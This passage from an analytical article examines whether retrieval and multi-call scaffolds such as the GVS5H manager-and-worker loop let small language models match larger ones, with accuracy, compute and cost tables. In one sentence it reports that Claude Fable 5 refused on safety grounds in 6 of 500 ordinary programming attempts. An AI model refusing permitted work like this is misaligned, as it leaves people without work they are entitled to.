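| Right alone, still right with guaranteed passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Net change with ordinary search (points) | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| Net change with guaranteed passage (points) | −1.3 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

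The much-quoted rise from 0% to about 15% is in the second row. It is a share of the questions that the model missed alone, so it leaves out the easier ones. The last row combines gains and losses. For the 7B model, the passage fixed 14.6% of the 81.5% of questions it had missed and spoiled 41.6% of the 18.5% it had got right:

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ +4.2 points.

Pandey reports this figure only for the 7B model; the other figures in the row come from the same calculation. All three models above 360 million parameters gained accuracy with the guaranteed passage but lost it with the ordinary search, which put the answer among its top five passages for only 16% of questions.

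Even so, 15% is very low for copying an answer out of a passage, and it conflicts with other measurements. Ning and colleagues calculated utilisation by dividing the share of missed questions that retrieval fixed by the share of all questions for which the retrieved passages contained the answer. Utilisation peaked near 42%, for their 1.7B and 4B models. The 14B model may have scored lower because of how utilisation is calculated. A large model misses only the harder questions, and the search probably finds answers to those less often than to questions overall.

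The guaranteed passages are the most likely explanation for the low figure. Pandey's collection was about 2% of English Wikipedia, and a passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer. It seems unlikely that so small a collection could answer three-quarters of the questions, so many passages probably mentioned the answer while discussing something else. In one error Pandey lists, a model replied that the context did not show who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage contained the name Andrew Lloyd Webber. If the passage was about something else he did, the reply was correct. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be accidental, and found that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed results by at most a point. But if accidental matches were also common among the higher-scoring passages, this check would not reveal their effect.

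Strict marking and model compression explain some of the rest. Exact match rejects a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and counting such answers raises the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. The four models in the table were also compressed to 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, which can reduce accuracy. Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B also fell, from 24.0% to 17.5%, when Pandey added ordinary search. Changing the instructions did not help much. A 3B model scored 19.5% without documents, 12.0% when told to answer from the context, and 12.5% when told to ignore the context if it was not useful.

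The damage to answers that were already right does not seem to be a general property of 7B models. Shao and colleagues' Llama-2 7B answered 64.1% of TriviaQA questions alone and 77.0% with retrieval. Even if retrieval had fixed every question the model had missed, it could have spoiled at most 36% of the model's right answers, and the true figure must be well below that. The five worked examples in their prompt may have helped by showing the model how to answer.

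Whether retrieval helps also depends on the share of questions the model can already answer. In Pandey's results for the 7B model with ordinary search, retrieval corrected 8.0% of the answers the model had got wrong and spoiled 51.2% of those it had got right. At those rates, retrieval raises the total score only if the model alone can answer fewer than 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2), or about 14%, of the questions. The model could answer 18.5%, so retrieval lowered its score. The same search might have raised its score on a test of obscure facts, where it would know fewer answers. The study is good evidence that poor search can make a small model less accurate, but weak evidence that small models cannot use retrieved text.

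### Questions that require reasoning

Models seem to learn to copy facts out of a passage early in training. Shao and colleagues compared Pythia, an older family of open models, with OLMo, which was trained on more and better text. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the two families got similar results from retrieval for the same amount of training computation. On the exam benchmarks MMLU and MedQA, Pythia stayed near chance with or without documents, even at 12 billion parameters, while OLMo improved. Exam questions often require a model to work out what a passage implies, and documents were little use to a model that could not do that.

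Older work had already found a similar limit. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested kNN-LM, which changes only a model's output probabilities. It did well on tasks that needed only pattern matching in the input, but badly on tasks that required combining several pieces of information into a new conclusion. It failed at those even with perfect retrieval. This result applies only partly to current systems, which put whole passages in the context, where the model can reason about them before answering.

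Current systems still have trouble with questions that require several facts. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, three benchmarks of such questions. A typical question asks for the birthplace of a certain film's director. Their retrieval system, KET-RAG, turns documents into a network of people, places and things and the relations between them, and supplies about 10,000 tokens of context per question.

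The answer was in that context for 77% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark, but the 8B model answered only 24% to 67% correctly. In 73% to 84% of its errors, the context had contained the answer. These figures somewhat overstate how often the model had the information it needed. When a question asks which of two films came out first, for example, the answer is one of the titles in the question, so almost any relevant passage contains it. Zarrinkia and colleagues therefore also counted only the questions whose context held every intermediate link. Reasoning failures were still the main cause of error in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Retrieval was also unusually easy, since the collections contained only paragraphs the benchmarks' designers had assembled for these questions.

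Zarrinkia and colleagues then added three aids, none of which required retraining. A structured prompt instructed the model to rewrite the question as a chain of statements with blanks, such as "Paradise Creek is a tributary of X, and X is a tributary of Y", and fill in the blanks from the context. A program cut the context by about 60%, keeping the parts closest in the network to the names in the question. The same 8B model also acted as a router, sorting questions by type, choosing a prompt for each, and trying another if the first produced no answer.

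| Accuracy (%) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain prompt | 67.0 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| 8B, all three aids | 79.8 | 35.6 | 64.8 |
| 70B, plain prompt | 78.0 | 35.2 | 48.8 |
| 70B, structured prompts and router | 82.4 | 47.0 | 66.4 |

With all three aids, the 8B model matched or beat the plain 70B model on every benchmark, at about a twelfth of the price per token. This comparison is also unmatched, but here the researchers also ran the 70B model with most of the same aids, and it regained the lead. Its margin was under 3 points on two benchmarks and more than 11 on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains of facts. The wider margin on MuSiQue agrees with the earlier calculation that each extra step favours the larger model.

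Part of the small model's gain came from answering more often. The prompts allowed "I don't know", which scored the same as a wrong answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the plain 8B model gave no answer to 46% of questions and the plain 70B model to 35%, while the 8B model with all the aids left 7% unanswered. A guess between two films is right half the time, so a model can raise its score by guessing, without connecting facts any better. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might not see the higher score as an improvement.

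Documents can help with harder exams if the collection is well chosen. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes CompactDS, a datastore built from a small set of varied sources that runs on a single machine. It improved results on every benchmark tested, for models from 8 to 70 billion parameters. A simple search of CompactDS also matched or beat Search-o1, a more complex system in which the model searches the web as it reasons. Shao and colleagues had suspected that their own weak exam results were partly due to missing sources such as textbooks, and the CompactDS results support this. But the 70B models improved too, so these results are not evidence that documents close the gap between small and large models on such exams.

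Retrieved documents help little with some reasoning problems. Singh and colleagues saw almost no change from retrieval on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. The search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Occasionally a passage contained a useful fact, such as the number of pints in a gallon, but the model still had to do the arithmetic.

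### Answers from the scientific literature

Retrieval suits questions about research papers because a good answer has to cite its sources and the relevant papers may be recent or obscure. OpenScholar (Asai et al., 2024) finds and re-ranks sections of papers, drafts an answer, and then revises it using feedback and citation checks. On 108 questions that each require several papers, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 3.79 for a Llama 3 model of the same size without documents. Its citations scored 42.8% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, while the model without documents scored zero.

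Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026) reported those results in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* and tried to get similar ones from a lighter system. Their system classifies each request, for example as a question, a summary or a lookup of an author's publication record, then searches either 165,000 full papers or a database of facts about publications. With no further training, retrieval lowered the average score of a 3B Llama model from 4.19 to 3.72 and that of an 8B model from 4.32 to 4.04, but raised their citation scores from zero to 18% and 25%. Training the 3B model on OpenScholar's data brought its average score to 4.00 at best, close to that of the 8B model with the same documents and no further training. Including a fully retrained 8B model would make the comparison more informative.

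Language models, not scientists, judged the answers in these tests. They graded organisation, coverage and relevance, but not accuracy. A fluent answer with no sources can score well on all three, so the drop in score does not show that retrieval made the answers less accurate. For a researcher who needs to check a claim, the citations may well matter more than the lost fraction of a point.

Kelber and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, which is easier to grade. Without documents, the 3B and 8B models both scored about 64% to 65%. When they received text from the abstract of the relevant paper, the 8B model reached 75.6%, while the 3B model scored 62.4%. Because this text certainly belonged to the question, the result is better evidence than accidental word matches that a very small model can fail to use a good passage. When the models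 had to search the 165,000 papers, which are mostly in computer science and physics, they fell to 49.1% and 45.9%, far below their scores without documents.

### What must be counted before retrieval is cheaper

The spending claim also depends on cost, and Emadi sets out what a fair comparison would have to include:

total cost = development + updates + the cost of every query.

The total cost of a system with retrieval includes training the model, building and updating the index, and ongoing storage. Each query adds the cost of the search and the extra computation needed to read the retrieved text. Emadi notes that Shao and colleagues compared training costs, and that a claim about total cost would have to include the other expenses. Shao and colleagues left the cost of answering queries to future work.

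Counting only training computation, retrieval appears to take far less than training a larger model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Indexing a token with Shao and colleagues' small retriever therefore takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train a 7B model on that token. The saving depends on the retriever's size, however, and Singh and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters. In their largest runs, indexing took about 12 times as much computation as training the 30-million-parameter model, and about a quarter as much as training the 3-billion-parameter one. The tiny models that gained most in answer probability used a retriever more than 250 times their size.

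Storage becomes substantial as the datastore grows. Singh and colleagues' 20-billion-token datastore took about 4 GB for the compressed index and up to 80 GB for the text. At the same rate, the text of a 1.4-trillion-token datastore would take about 5.6 TB. Search also adds delay. With only 500,000 passages, Pandey measured about 230 milliseconds per query for embedding search and 3.5 milliseconds for word matching with BM25.

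Longer contexts can offset much of the computation saved by using a smaller model. Five of Singh and colleagues' passages could fill the model's 4,096-token context, while a typical question has 128 tokens. Reading 32 times as much text takes a small model roughly as much computation as a model 32 times its size would need to read the question alone. The small model still needs less memory and less computation to write its answer, but the overall saving is far smaller than one would expect from the parameter counts. For the 1B and 3B models, Singh and colleagues estimate that a million queries add about 2% to the computation of the largest training runs. At that rate, the added computation would equal that used for training after 45 to 50 million queries.

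Emadi points out that a buyer can ignore the cost of training an existing model because that money is already spent, while a comparison of the two technologies has to include it. Someone choosing between the 1.7B and 4B models that Ning and colleagues tested can download either one without paying for its training. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model needs about 4.6 GB less memory. But to match the larger model's accuracy on Natural Questions, it needs a collection four times as large, which means indexing, storing and updating another 66 million web pages. That might be worthwhile for a company that already runs a search engine, but the larger model would probably be cheaper for most other users.

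## Experiments that put a small model in a loop of repeated calls

Retrieval does little for a new programming problem, so scaffolds for this kind of work instead call the model several times on each problem and carry its notes and drafts from one call to the next. GVS5H, the scaffold in the opening case, works this way, and Gao and colleagues published enough detail to trace where much of the gain comes from.

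### How the GVS5H loop works

The scaffold uses only one model, although the name is short for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans" and Gao and colleagues advertise the result as "Five Qwen3.8-27B Models Match Claude Fable 5". The scaffold calls the model repeatedly, about 6.5 times per problem for Qwen3.8-27B, and each call starts with a fresh context. The calls share a folder containing the problem, a plan, notes and the current program. Some calls act as a manager and others as a worker, differing mainly in their instructions.

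1. The manager reads the problem and writes a strategy of three to six sentences, plus three to six initial tasks.
2. A worker brainstorms. It identifies the main difficulty and adds possible approaches and pitfalls to the notes, but does not write a solution.
3. The manager merges the plan and the brainstorm into one task list. It then either declares the problem solved or assigns a single next task.
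4. A new worker carries out that task and rewrites both the program and the notes.
5. The scaffold runs the program on the problem's public tests, where it can, and gives the manager the first failure. If the manager has declared the problem solved and a test fails, the loop continues anyway. Otherwise the manager assigns the next task.
6. If the loop stops without the manager's approval, one last worker writes the final program.

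The loop runs for at most ten rounds and stops early if the manager assigns the same task twice in a row. Each call can write at most 128,000 tokens. When a worker reaches that limit, another call summarises its unfinished reasoning so that the ideas are not lost.

For comparison, Gao and colleagues gave each model the same problem in a single call, with the same basic instructions but no files, tests or second attempts.

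### The scores

| Model | One call | In the loop | Gain | Difference from Fable 5 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | +25.6 | +2.0 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | +8.8 | +2.6 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | +3.6 | +1.6 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | +7.2 | −2.4 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | +10.8 | −9.2 | 0.001 |
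| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | not run | | | |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion for each token. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of Terra or Luna.

All five gains from the loop are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The p-values in the table are for the difference from Fable 5, and none of the three leads over it is significant. Gao and colleagues calculated the table's p-values by taking the difference between the two systems on each of the 100 problems, randomly flipping the signs of those differences 200,000 times, and counting how often the average was at least as extreme as the real one. They then adjusted for having tested five models. The evidence of being at least as good as Fable 5 on problems like these is strongest for Flash-Next, because its data are consistent with a deficit of at most about 0.1 of a point.

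The grader repairs described earlier helped some models more than others. Fable 5 never wrote the kind of program that the input fault affected, so it gained nothing from that repair, while Terra's score in the loop rose by 12.6 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that smaller models gain more from the loop. A model's starting score seems to matter at least as much, since models that start low have more failures to correct. In earlier tests, they switched off the reasoning that models do before answering. Kimi K3, by far the largest model with a published size, gained the most in those tests, rising from 33.4% to 65.0%. Qwen3.6-35B, with 35 billion parameters, fell from 28.2% to 27.4%.

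### Where the 25.6 points come from

In five runs through 100 problems, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in the loop but failed in a single call on 134 attempts, and did the reverse on 6. The difference of 128 out of 500 attempts is the gain of 25.6 points.

Some of those failures happened because the model reached the 128,000-token limit, as it did in 150 of its 500 single calls. In 35 attempts, it produced no program. The loop solved 28 of those 35, which accounts for 5.6 points. The limit may have caused other failures, since the grader sometimes had to mark a draft from unfinished reasoning.

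Gao and colleagues originally let the single calls run to 250,000 tokens, then cut them back to match the loop. At full length, the single calls scored 70.0%, only 3.2 points higher than when cut. This gain overlaps with the 5.6 points because some of the same empty attempts produced answers when given more tokens, so the two figures can't be added.

Even with a limit of 250,000 tokens, the model hit the limit in 124 calls, and in eight of them its reasoning became unstable and it never produced a program. In one case it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. The loop's shorter steps prevent this failure, while a higher token limit does not. That is useful to anyone running this model, but a larger model without this particular fault would not need the shorter steps.

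Most of the gain remains when the empty attempts are excluded. On the other 465 attempts, the single call succeeded 71.8% of the time and the loop about 93%. Terra and Luna never hit the limit and still gained 7.2 and 10.8 points, so the loop must do more than prevent overruns.

One thing the scaffold adds is feedback from running the program. It can run public tests on 73 of the 100 problems; the other 27 have tests in a format it does not support. These tests are usually the examples printed with the problem, so the prompt for a single call includes them, but the model cannot run its program to check whether it passes. A person could provide the same feedback, without a manager or a plan, by pasting the program into a test runner and asking the model to fix any errors.

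The tests are probably not the whole explanation either. An earlier version of the scaffold had no public tests and allowed only four rounds, yet it raised MiniMax-M3, an open model with 428 billion parameters, from 62% to 69%. That was a single run, and scores varied by about 4.5 points between runs. The same version raised Qwen3.6-35B from 26% to 44% with reasoning on, largely because the model finished and returned a program for 68 of the 100 problems in the loop, compared with 34 alone.

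Gao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to splitting problems into parts and keeping notes between calls. Their transcripts show how this can help. On one problem, Qwen3.8-27B found the right approach in its single call but used all 250,000 tokens questioning special cases before writing the program. In the loop, it put the same approach into the plan, and a worker implemented it. The loop solved that problem in all five runs. On another problem, Terra wrote a 4,615-character program that was wrong in a single call, and a correct 1,860-character program in the loop.

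These transcripts cover only one selected success per model, so they cannot show how often each mechanism operates. The loop can also make an answer worse. When brainstorming on one problem, Qwen3.6-35B identified the method that had worked in a single call, rejected it as too error-prone, and chose a slower one, which a worker then implemented with a bug. Measuring how much each part of the loop contributes would require removing the plan, the notes and the tests one at a time.

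### What the loop might do for Fable 5

Gao and colleagues never ran Fable 5 in the loop. It failed 9.6% of attempts in single calls, so it would need to correct about a fifth of those failures to match Qwen3.8-27B's 92.4% success rate. The five models they tested in the final version of the loop corrected between 31% and 77% of their failures.

The closest comparison is Claude Opus 5, which rose from 88% to 95% in the earlier scaffold, correcting more than half of its failures and reaching the highest score in the paper. Kimi K3 gained nothing under the same conditions, and both results come from single runs, so Fable 5's gain remains uncertain. Fable 5 also refused on safety grounds in 6 of its 500 attempts. Those failures are unrelated to programming ability, and it might have refused again on another call.

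Still, Opus 5's result is a reason not to assume that a strong model would gain little from the loop. If Fable 5 corrected the same share of its failures as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the smallest share in the main test, it would score about 93.4%, slightly above every smaller model in the loop.

### Computation and cost

The rule of thumb used earlier for reading text also works for writing it, so

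operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens written.

For one run through the 100 problems, Qwen3.8-27B in the loop wrote 18.6 million tokens:

2 × (27 × 10⁹) × (18.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The table applies the formula to the other models with a published size.

| System | Score | Tokens written (millions) | Operations | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, one call | 66.8% | 7.4 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $18.95 |
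| Qwen3.8-27B, loop | 92.4% | 18.6 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one call | 84.2% | 5.8 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | $2.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, loop | 93.0% | 11.8 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one call | 88.4% | 2.9 | 9.2 × 10¹⁶ | $3.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, loop | 92.0% | 12.5 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $15.43 |
| Claude Fable 5, one call | 90.4% | 1.2 | unknown | $61.11 |

These figures are rough because they exclude reading the input, which would add about a tenth to the loop's totals, and because the formula leaves out the extra computation for attention over a long text.

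Qwen3.8-27B has the fewest parameters in the table, but in the loop it uses the most computation of any system whose computation can be estimated. It performs about seven times as many operations as Flash-Next does in the loop. Flash-Next has more than four times as many parameters but uses only 6 billion of them per token. Fable 5 wrote so few tokens that it would have to use about 420 billion parameters per token to match Qwen3.8-27B's computation in the loop. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many it uses, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion and MiniMax-M3 about 23 billion, so Qwen3.8-27B may well have done more computation than Fable 5.

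The loop's extra cost per additional problem solved ranges from $0.34 for Flash-Next to $3.33 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Qwen3.8-27B at $1.13. Fable 5 costs $0.68 per solved problem on average. Much of the saving over Fable 5 comes from low prices rather than the loop. In a single call, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came within two points of Fable 5 at about an eighteenth of the cost.

Prices can change quickly too. Gao and colleagues note that if Qwen3.8-27B's price were 28% higher, which is within the range that hosting companies charge, it would lose its cost advantage over Fable 5. Its remaining advantage would be that people can run it on their own hardware. The case for paying for a loop is stronger with Luna, which scored 81.2% in the loop for $1.50, while Terra, a more expensive model from the same family, scored 80.8% in one call for $3.41.

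### Later reruns

The comparison with Fable 5 went out of date within weeks. In *Is the cheap model good enough?*, Bennett (2026) considered replacing Claude Opus 5.5, his everyday model, with Qwen3.8 Flash in the GVS5H loop. Bennett writes for Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. He used problems from the same set and the same limits on reasoning and output. Qwen in the loop solved a similar share of problems to a single call to Opus 5.5 and cost two cents less per solved problem, but its median time was 37 minutes, compared with 21 seconds for the single call.

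The amount of text roughly accounts for the delay. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Flash-Next wrote about 118,000 tokens per problem in the loop, which would take 39 minutes at 50 tokens per second. The calls depend on one another, so the scaffold cannot run them all at once. Bennett had aimed for 15 seconds, short enough that a programmer would wait for the answer. Few people would wait over half an hour to save two cents, but the loop could still suit work left to run overnight.

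The saving was so small partly because Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Fable 5. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), while Gao and colleagues paid $10 and $50 for Fable 5. At Opus 5.5's prices, Fable 5's cost per solved problem would fall from 68 cents to about 27 cents. Flash-Next cost about 6 cents in the loop in Gao and colleagues' tests, so the lower prices alone do not explain a gap of only two cents. Either Opus 5.5 wrote fewer tokens than Fable 5, or the loop cost Bennett more than it cost Gao and colleagues.

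Another rerun used Memdoor, a program that coordinates coding agents. *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the original GVS5H scaffold scored 9.6 and a single call to Fable 5 scored 8.0. But Blanco (2026) points out in *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* that the test had only ten problems. A model that solves 90.4% of such problems would get eight or fewer out of ten right about a quarter of the time, so this rerun adds little evidence.

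### Giving both sides the same computation

A model may score higher in a loop simply because it can write more. Researchers raised this objection long before GVS5H. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared several elaborate methods with self-consistency, a simple method that runs a model on the same question repeatedly and takes the most common answer. Each method could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. The elaborate methods included a debate, in which six copies of a model answered and then revised their answers over three rounds, and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own attempt and tries again.

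With equal budgets, simple voting usually matched or beat the elaborate methods on tests of mathematics, common sense and questions that combine several facts. Wang and colleagues found that when copies of a model debated, their answers became less varied with each round, which may have led them to settle on the same mistake. In simple voting, the attempts are separate and stay independent. If a model chooses the right one of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes is right about 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

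The exception was a method called Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several partial solutions, judges them, and continues with the best. On a number puzzle, GPT-4 did far better with this method than with voting, even allowing for cost, but the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse with it than with voting.

Those models are now old, and current ones do much of their reasoning within a single call. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models from three families. They gave a single model and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. In the team most like GVS5H, a planner divides a question into steps, workers take the steps in turn, and a final call combines the results. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two question sets, in which every question requires several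 facts.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single model | Planner and workers | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The teams beat the single model only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for a model to reason usefully. With larger budgets, the single model scored highest on average, though the best team nearly matched it at 10,000 tokens. The planner and workers stayed about four points behind. The budgets were upper limits that models did not have to reach, and Tran and Kiela could measure the Gemini models' reasoning only approximately.

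Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that one member of a team passes to another. Because the team derives M from C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the full text does, so an ideal reader would never do worse with the full text. Real models are not ideal readers, and a long or confusing text can mislead them. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the planner and workers overtook the single model.

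This exception may matter for GVS5H. In a single call, Qwen3.8-27B wrote an average of 74,000 tokens per problem, far more than Tran and Kiela allowed, and its reasoning sometimes became muddled. Starting a new call with a short note could plausibly work better than continuing from that text. The loop also receives test results from outside the model, which the inequality does not cover. Tran and Kiela's results are good evidence against assuming that teams reason better, but they do not show that the GVS5H loop would do worse than a single call given equal compute.

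Gao and colleagues cite both papers but chose not to equalise tokens. They reply that the loop "necessarily spends more than a single call", and they want to know whether the extra spending improves the solutions and costs less than moving to a larger model. This is a reasonable question for a buyer. On their figures, Flash-Next in the loop is clearly a better buy than Fable 5, but Bennett's rerun gives much less reason to choose it over Opus 5.5.

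Even a buyer should know whether a simpler use of the same tokens would work as well. Per problem, Qwen3.8-27B writes about as many tokens in the loop as it would in two and a half single calls, and Flash-Next writes about as many as it would in two. Voting does not work well for programs, because two correct programs rarely look alike, but a scaffold could make several independent attempts and submit one that passes the public tests. If that scored 92%, the gain would come from extra attempts and testing, and the manager would be unnecessary.

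### Agent teams on larger projects

Programming-contest problems are short, and most fit into a single call. Splitting up the work might help more on a large project with separable parts. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, first as a single agent (a model that works through a task with tools) and then as a team. In a team, a lead agent could give parts of the job to up to five others at a time. The score is the average share of its tests that each application passed.

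| Model and reasoning effort | Score, single → team | Cost per application | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12 → 12 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20 → 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 75 → 174 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort is statistically significant (p = 0.005). Vals AI ran each arrangement once, and the data are consistent with Opus 5.5's team at maximum effort scoring anywhere from 1.4 points below the single agent to 8.3 points above it. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, mostly because every agent rereads the specification and its own work at each call.

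As with GVS5H, the system with the lowest starting score gained the most. But the simpler change of raising a single agent's effort from medium to maximum helped Sol more, adding 11.4 points. It also cost more than the medium-effort team and took three times as long.

Running Sol as a team also did not make it a cheaper substitute for Opus 5.5. Sol's best team scored 90.4% at $8.54 per application, while a single Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored 91.5% at $4.08. Neither company has disclosed its model's size, so the comparison can't show the effect of parameter count, but it is evidence against a general rule that money spent on organising a weaker model buys more than money spent on a stronger one.

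## Experiments that vary the model and the scaffold separately

The GVS5H comparison is missing one combination of model and scaffold because nobody ran Fable 5 in the loop. Other research groups have run each of their models in every scaffold they tested, which statisticians call a factorial design. This lets them measure how much of a score comes from the model, how much from the scaffold, and how much from how well a particular pair works together.

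### Dividing a score between model and scaffold

Suppose a small and a large model each take a test twice, once with plain calls and once in a scaffold, with these invented scores:

| | Plain | Scaffolded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Large model | 65 | 85 | +20 |

An unmatched comparison picks out the 70 and the 65, and the small model wins by 5 points. The whole table gives a different picture. The model effect is the large model's average advantage when both models have the same help:

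[(65 − 40) + (85 − 70)] / 2 = 20.

The scaffold effect is the average gain from the scaffold when the model stays the same:

[(70 − 40) + (85 − 65)] / 2 = 25.

The interaction is the large model's gain from the scaffold minus the small model's, 20 − 30 = −10 points. It is negative because the scaffold narrowed the gap between the models from 25 points to 15. The small model's 30-point gain is larger than the original 25-point gap, so the small model with the scaffold beats the large model without it by 5 points, even though the large model is 20 points better on average. The narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that the scaffold helped the small model more, because the large model had fewer failures to correct. The scaffold fixed 30 of the small model's 60 failures (50%) and 20 of the large model's 35 (57%).

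With more than two models or scaffolds, no single difference describes an effect, so researchers usually report shares of variance. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

Here an effect is the distance between one model's (or scaffold's) average and the overall average. The share of variance due to the model, the scaffold or their interaction is the sum of its squared contributions over the grid, divided by the total for all three. Squaring makes small effects look even smaller relative to large ones. In the invented table, the overall average is 65, the two models lie 10 points either side of it, the two scaffolds lie 12.5 points either side, and the interaction moves each score by 2.5. The model therefore accounts for 38% of the variance, the scaffold for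 60% and the interaction for only 2%, although the interaction reduced the gap between the models by 10 points.

Without a grid of models and scaffolds, people have to compare figures from different tests. The survey by Guo and colleagues, for example, reports GPT-4o's scores on software bugs in different scaffolds and the Qwen3.5 models' web-browsing scores in a single scaffold. Both the scaffold and the model clearly matter, but these figures cannot show which matters more, because the tests and the models differ.

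### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten points on another, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to raise the score by the same amount without the improvement. They surveyed published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other improvements made after the main training. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

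To calculate the gain, a researcher tests plain models trained with different amounts of compute, fits a curve to their scores, and finds where the curve reaches the scaffolded model's score. Suppose that the large model in the invented table took ten times as much training compute as the small one, and that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase then adds 25 points, so the small model's 30-point gain is equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 10^(30/25), or about 16. The large model's 20-point gain would be equivalent to a factor of about 6, but only if the line continues beyond the large model, which the table doesn't show.

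The compute equivalent of a scaffold's gain depends heavily on the slope of the curve relating score to compute, which flattens near the top of a test. In the Llama 3.1 example from Guo and colleagues, using about 4.4 times the GPU hours raised the MMLU score by 2.6 points. At that rate, a scaffold that added 5 points would count as a seventeenfold gain in compute, mostly because scores were already close to the maximum.

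A compute-equivalent gain has no finite value when the scaffold supplies something that training cannot. A model with a search tool can easily report a price that changed this morning, but no amount of training compute lets a closed-book model do so. The same tool may add nothing on a mathematics problem, so a compute-equivalent gain applies only to one kind of task and one starting model. Calculating it also requires a series of models that differ only in training compute, and few leading developers publish the figures.

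Even a reliable value would not translate directly into model size, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Sixteen times the compute might be used to train a model with four times the parameters on four times the text. The value also excludes the compute needed to run the scaffold on every query.

### Studies that find large scaffold effects

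GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each. In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second scaffold, the model writes a short plan in one call, carries it out with tools in another, and accepts the answer or sends it back in a third. In the third scaffold, the model writes a full plan without tools, then follows it in a fresh call. The table gives accuracy on the 86 harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault spoiled.

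| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
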